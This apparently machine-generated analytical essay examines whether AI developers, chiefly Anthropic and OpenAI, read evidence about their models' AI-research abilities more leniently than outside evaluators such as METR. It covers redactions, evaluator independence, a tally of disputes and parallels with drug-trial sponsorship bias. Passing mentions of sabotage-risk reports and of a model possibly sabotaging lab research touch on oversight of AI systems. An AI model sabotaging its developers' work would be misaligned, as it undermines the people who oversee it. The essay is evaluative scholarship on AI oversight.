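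In 2026, METR dealt with changes to drafts by publishing two versions of its reviews. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, one version covers Anthropic's text of 11 February and the other its text of 3 March, with an appendix on the differences. METR did the same for the February risk report. These reviews are firm evidence that drafts change before publication. It is only a guess that important disputes have disappeared in the process, but the 2025 pilot would be the place to look for them.

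### The price of staying welcome

An evaluator that upsets a developer may not get access next time. The best evidence that this affects what evaluators publish is METR's account of the pilot. METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced its offer of silent exits and its "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

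METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping a weak and marginal claim is ordinary good editing. But an evaluator who wants to be invited back may start judging more claims weak and marginal without noticing. The omissions also make the developers harder to rank. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report on the industry, so if it thought one company's view of its own models was much more optimistic than another's, readers of the public report would struggle to find out.

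Critics question the evaluators' capacity and independence as well as the wording. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR has too few staff for the role and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties as close as some of these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

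The comparison with banks is open to criticism, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The suspicion that METR's ties have softened its verdicts has less support. In May METR published its view that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic then gave it more access. In November METR wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company said they had not crossed. So at one company, criticism has not ended METR's role. This doesn't show how often METR softened its wording, or how a company less committed to outside review would have reacted.

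Evaluators could also protect their relationship with a developer by declining awkward work, but there is no documented case of METR doing this. METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report did leave out the risk that a model might sabotage work inside the laboratory, which METR had covered for GPT-5. METR explained that it had found the limits of the subject hard to define and that a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with the developer. The omission was due to limited access rather than politeness.

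### Verdicts that readers have to take on trust

METR's November assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to protect. It acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Mowshowitz particularly regretted the loss of METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

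Earlier reports had smaller versions of this problem. Sato, of METR, listed what its GPT-5 report had left out: details of the checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had shared with the company. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions. The missing material did matter for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because METR used OpenAI's confidential information to support its 60-day allowance for unreleased models.

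Anthropic said it made its November redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason deserves more weight than an ordinary claim of commercial secrecy because the danger being assessed is that AI research speeds up too much. A public account of how one laboratory sped up might help its rivals do the same. But the redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, and an outsider can't separate the two motives without seeing what Anthropic removed.

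In a personal essay from before the assessment came out, Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators' competence. She also saw a benefit in companies learning safety practices from one another, such as how to monitor models, whereas Anthropic worried about rivals learning how to make models better. The two positions conflict only where the same evidence reveals both safety practices and ways to improve models. A general finding about bottlenecks would probably help rivals less than a description of how Anthropic got around them.

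Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. When METR investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. Even so, she thinks careful readers can interpret that report about as well as she can. Outside readers could not do the same with the November assessment, because so much of its best evidence was missing.

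Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a sceptic could just as easily suppose that some of it pointed to a lower figure. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let people the company did not choose read the full report.

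## Have developers been systematically more lenient than outside evaluators?

In the published disputes, the developer's reading was usually the milder one. But all of these disputes involve the same company, Anthropic, almost all involve the same evaluator, METR, and the two sides agreed about as often as they differed. Readers also can't check much of the evidence behind any single dispute.

### What counts as lenient

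A developer or an outsider can be the more lenient side over four things:

- the score, when one of them measures less ability in the same model on the same test
- the verdict, when one of them puts the model further below the threshold
- the risk level, when one of them rates the danger lower
- the strength of the evidence, when one of them claims that the same results make a stronger case for safety

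When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that spring, it agreed with the company about the risk level but not about the strength of the evidence. This case would be counted as an agreement in a comparison of risk levels alone.

Scores can differ a great deal depending on who runs the test. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares two results for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21, while METR had earlier measured 0.51. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's own test, so the difference between the two testers was ten times the difference between the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. A weaker scaffold could explain the gap even if nobody at Anthropic wanted a low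 score. Anthropic's score is still the more lenient one, because "lenient" here means that a result makes the model look less capable, whatever the tester's motive.

Developers would be systematically more lenient if, across several companies and evaluators, they gave the milder reading clearly more often than chance would produce. If one company always gives a milder reading than one evaluator, the cause may be a habit of either one.

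### The documented pairs

The table covers readings of AI research ability and the risks that follow from it.

| Case | Type of reading | Developer's reading | Outsider's reading | More lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on RE-Bench | Score | 0.21 | 0.51 | Developer |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Verdict | Below High | Automation of research very unlikely | Neither |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk level | Very low | Very low | Neither |
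| Claude Opus 4.6 | Evidence | Enough for "very low" | Not enough | Developer |
| Staff speedup from Claude Mythos Preview | Score | About 4 times | About 1.55 times | Outsider |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Verdict | Below High | Below Critical, no view on High | Neither |
| Anthropic's models of July 2026 | Risk level | Low | Low | Neither |
| Anthropic's models of July 2026 | Verdict | Pace not yet doubled | Threshold plausibly crossed | Developer |
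| Anthropic's models of July 2026 | Evidence | A flat "not yet" | "Roughly 2" more informative | Developer |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Verdict | No sustained doubling due to AI | Nothing inconsistent found | Neither |

The outside evaluator is Redwood Research for the staff speedup and METR in the other rows. Anthropic is the developer in eight of the ten rows, including all five in which the readings differ. Google DeepMind has no row because no outside evaluator has published a verdict on its claims about AI research.

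Some of the agreements are weak. METR gave no opinion on whether Sol had reached High, the threshold that mattered for OpenAI. For Opus 5.5, METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the result. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the substance, but a summary it could edit is not an independent second opinion.

The classification is also debatable. Anthropic believed that the fourfold figure from its staff was somewhat too high, and Redwood Research had low confidence in its own lower figure, so that row could arguably be removed. The last two rows about July 2026 concern the same sentence of a report and could arguably be merged.

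### What the count can support

If neither side tended to be milder, each difference would be like a coin toss. The chance that the developer would be the milder side in at least *k* of *n* differences is then:

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

If developers and outside evaluators were equally likely to be the more lenient side, developers would be more lenient in all five rows about 3 percent of the time. Many researchers would accept that result as a real effect. In the table, developers are more lenient in four of the five rows, and at least four would happen by chance 19 percent of the time. Leaving out the row on staff speedup would make it four out of four, which would happen by chance 6 percent of the time. Also merging the two rows about the same sentence would make it three out of three, or 12.5 percent. Someone who already knows the cases can therefore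 change the result a lot by making defensible choices about what to count.

Even the 3 percent would be misleading, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent. Anthropic supplied all five differences, with overlapping staff and one house style for risk reports. METR supplied the outside reading in four of them. A person who finds a company's first report overconfident will probably look for the same fault in its second. Statisticians have a standard correction for related observations:

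$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of cases and *ρ* is how strongly they resemble one another, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for identical ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, which is only a guess, five cases carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones, so even if all five pointed the same way, that would not be a reason to suspect a systematic difference.

The test also leaves out the five rows where the two sides agreed. With those included, the developer was more lenient in four of the ten rows. In the published record so far, then, developers have not usually read the evidence more leniently than outside evaluators, although Anthropic has usually been milder when it and METR differed. Some disagreements may also be missing from that record, because developers could have vetoed some of METR's reviews.

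The record would have to be much larger to help. If developers were the more lenient side in three out of four differences, it would take about 25 independent differences to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level.

### Four explanations for the lean

If developers are more lenient, each possible explanation makes a prediction that the others don't. A company may want to avoid the consequences of crossing a threshold, may know its models better than an outsider does, or may demand more certainty before declaring a threshold crossed. Or the evaluators may be the biased ones, because they benefit from finding danger.

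| Explanation | Observation that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| Commercial interest | The company's private estimate is less lenient than its public one, and the gap grows with the cost of crossing the threshold |
| Better inside knowledge | Outsiders come round to the developer's public reading as they get more access |
| A higher bar for a crossing | Asked for a probability, both sides give the same number |
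| Evaluators' incentive to find risk | Later events show the warnings to be too high, or a second outsider with the same access reads the evidence more mildly |

There is one good piece of evidence that commercial interest makes developers more lenient. In August 2026, Anthropic told METR privately that it might already be over a factor of 2, but told the public that it was "not yet" there. Inside knowledge can't explain the difference, because the company knew the same things when it wrote both versions. The public version may have lost the qualification through ordinary summarizing, which often drops qualifications, but this was the most important one.

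Developers have also published ratings that went against their own interests. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI rated all three models High for both biology and cybersecurity, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, quotes the company as saying that it had never before given a High rating to the smaller, faster members of a model family. In September 2026, it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Those ratings required extra safeguards, but OpenAI could still sell the models. A Critical rating for AI self-improvement would force it to halt development. If self-interest makes developers lenient, they should therefore be most lenient about AI research. All the differences in the table concern AI research, but so does most of METR's work, so differences would show up there in any case.

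The evidence is mixed on whether inside knowledge makes evaluators more lenient. When METR saw Anthropic's private evidence about Opus 4.6, the risk looked lower to it than the public report alone had suggested. In the autumn, more access made METR less lenient. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. After eleven weeks inside the company, it put the pace at around twice the old rate, which was closer to Anthropic's private estimate and further from Anthropic's public statement.

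The higher bar best explains the August verdict. Anthropic asked whether the doubling had happened and METR asked whether it plausibly had, so they could have reached different verdicts even if they thought it equally likely.

The company chooses its own bar, though, so a high one may also reflect its interests. Under the burden of proof in Anthropic's policy before February 2026, an estimate just below 2 would easily have led to the opposite conclusion. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the company is equally demanding about uncertain evidence in its favor.

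Mowshowitz doubts that any frontier company applies its thresholds literally. He expects that a company would rewrite a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and would act as though the model had crossed it if the model was technically below it but obviously dangerous. If he is right, a lenient verdict matters less than it seems, because the safeguards don't depend on it. But the written policy also fails at its purpose of letting people predict what the company will do.

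The evaluators' incentives deserve the same scrutiny. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, and it relies on donations. A report of a crossed threshold attracts more attention than a report of nothing worrying. Evaluators also risk little by writing that a threshold was "plausibly crossed", since almost no later event could prove them wrong.

The rest of METR's record doesn't suggest a bias towards finding danger. It published a trial in which AI made programmers slower, cleared GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and publishes corrections that shorten its own time-horizon estimates. When it was wrong about Anthropic's pace, it had expected too little acceleration. METR also has a reason to be lenient, because it needs the companies to give it access again. But no second evaluator has had the same access to Anthropic's data, so METR's reading can't be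 checked against an independent one.

### Strong at the launch, weak at the threshold

If commercial interest shapes a company's judgments, we would expect the company to stress its models' high ability to customers and their low ability when it judges whether they have crossed a threshold. A company that generally underrated its models would do so in both settings.

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic published two documents about Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), written for customers, called the model a "major step up" from its predecessor. It reported that one tester had used the model to move 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, "work that would have taken an engineering team weeks". The system card described the model as "far from substituting" for Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

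OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.6 show the same contrast. The company rated Sol below High for AI self-improvement, though Mowshowitz quotes it as calling the model a "step function better" than GPT-5.5.

Developers' statements fit the pattern that self-interest would predict, but an honest company could produce the same pattern. A model can be superb at migrating code, which is a well-defined job with a clear check at the end, without being able to run a research project. Launch pages also report the best result from the most impressed tester, while a threshold concerns what the model can do reliably. The contrast between a launch claim and a threshold judgment counts against a developer only where both are about the same ability.

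One of OpenAI's verdicts comes close. In discussing Sol's behaviour as a coding agent, OpenAI wrote that using the model internally had allowed it to "significantly accelerate our development process". The High threshold also concerns how much a model helps OpenAI's research staff. A significant acceleration could still fall short of that threshold, but OpenAI needed to explain how far short to support its verdict, and it didn't.

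The strongest evidence against the interest hypothesis is that companies sometimes play down their own impressive figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the company's figure for an eightfold rise in merged code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A company that wanted only to impress would have left that out, although the caveat also suits a company that doesn't want readers to conclude that its research has doubled in speed.

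Developers overstated results in launch material before any of these thresholds existed, and not necessarily in bad faith. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives the example of PaLM, a Google language model whose published results made it look stronger than it turned out to be. Most people later judged it worse than an earlier OpenAI model for most uses, partly because it gained little from prompts that asked it to reason in steps. The essay points out that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate, because measuring a model's performance is hard. For the same reason, understated claims need not be deliberate either.

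### Audits of developers' claims

A few outsiders have reviewed published evaluations from several developers together. Stein-Perlman's main complaint in June 2025 was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported strong results and then concluded that their models were not too dangerous, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on most of its biology tests. It still concluded that o3 was below its High threshold, and didn't state what result would have changed that conclusion. Another OpenAI model solved 70 percent of the professional-level hacking challenges it was given, and the company named no score that would count as dangerous. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice biology tests without human scores for comparison. When Anthropic reported on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it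 said one of its biology tests was too saturated to rule anything out, but it didn't repeat the warning when it reported on the Claude 4 models.

Of the four kinds of leniency, these complaints mostly concern the one about the strength of the evidence. Stein-Perlman didn't show that any of the verdicts was wrong.

The post also argues that developers' scores are too low, because companies test their models with poor tools or allow only one attempt. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Allowing more attempts can raise a score that much, since a model that passes a task 15 percent of the time will pass it at least once in eight independent attempts about 73 percent of the time. Which figure is right depends on whether someone can easily pick out the successful attempt. In research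 with a measurable goal they often can, so the higher score is usually more relevant to the risk. Google DeepMind made this correction itself, and it made the evaluation less lenient.

Stein-Perlman admits to picking the worst examples of poor testing, because the public information is too thin for a systematic comparison. The post is also a year and a half old and deals mostly with biology and hacking. One reader defended Anthropic's very high thresholds on the ground that current tests are a poor measure of real usefulness, so a strong score needn't mean danger. But by the same reasoning, a weak score can't reassure anyone either, and a company can't cite one to clear a model.

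Outside auditors' reports have a similar problem. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of published AI evaluations, found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a developer or an auditor had more reason to be biased when the two disagree. METR does better than most by opening its reports with a note on independence.

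The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In the summer 2025 edition, only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to such risks. Most recorded disputes with outside evaluators also involve these three. The other four had published so little that evaluators had few results to dispute. A count of disputes therefore leaves out the companies that may be the most lenient and makes the most open ones look the worst.

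A year later, a panel of experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority for decisions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports overall grades of C+ for Anthropic and C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The reviewers accused those three and Meta of "moving the goalposts", because all four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems neared a danger threshold.

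These grades are about policies and openness, so they can't show whether a particular verdict was too lenient. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly notes that the scores don't certify how safely any individual model performs. The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before Anthropic's July policy and before METR's staff began working inside the company.

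The institute is not a neutral judge either. Its chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the results by saying AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". eWeek reports that Anthropic's numerical score was 2.66. A B- starts at 2.7 on the American grading scale the institute uses, so Anthropic got a C+, although its score was much closer to a B-. The institute applied the boundary literally, as Anthropic did a month later when it described an estimate just under 2 as "not yet" 2. In both cases the result suited the organisation that applied the boundary.

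### What drug trials can and can't add

Medical researchers have studied the effect of commercial interest on research for decades, with far more cases than AI evaluation offers. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with those that had other sponsors.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95% interval | Quality of evidence |
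|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 | Not graded |

If half of the independent studies of some product were favourable, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 percent of the sponsored ones were. That is a real bias, but most individual studies would come out the same whoever had paid for them. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 200 studies in each group, and the AI record has only ten rows.

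The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and unsponsored studies on most standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that the usual checklists can't detect. So an evaluator can't confirm that a developer interpreted its test results fairly just by confirming that it ran the tests properly.

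The last row of the table is the most similar to the AI cases. Conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies, so part of the problem arose after the data were collected. METR likewise objected to how Anthropic drew its conclusions, saying the February report relied too heavily on a staff survey.

The comparison with drug trials fails in other ways. A drug company wants its trials to show a large effect, because that sells the drug. An AI developer wants its model to look capable in a launch post but less capable when measured against a safety threshold. Cochrane's reviewers could compare manufacturers with many independent sponsors, but most independent AI evaluations come from one organisation, which gets free access from the companies it assesses. A safety verdict is a claim about harm, and the review combined only four papers on harms. The confidence interval for the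 ratio between sponsored and other studies runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might report reassuring results on harms about a third less often than others, or nearly three times as often.
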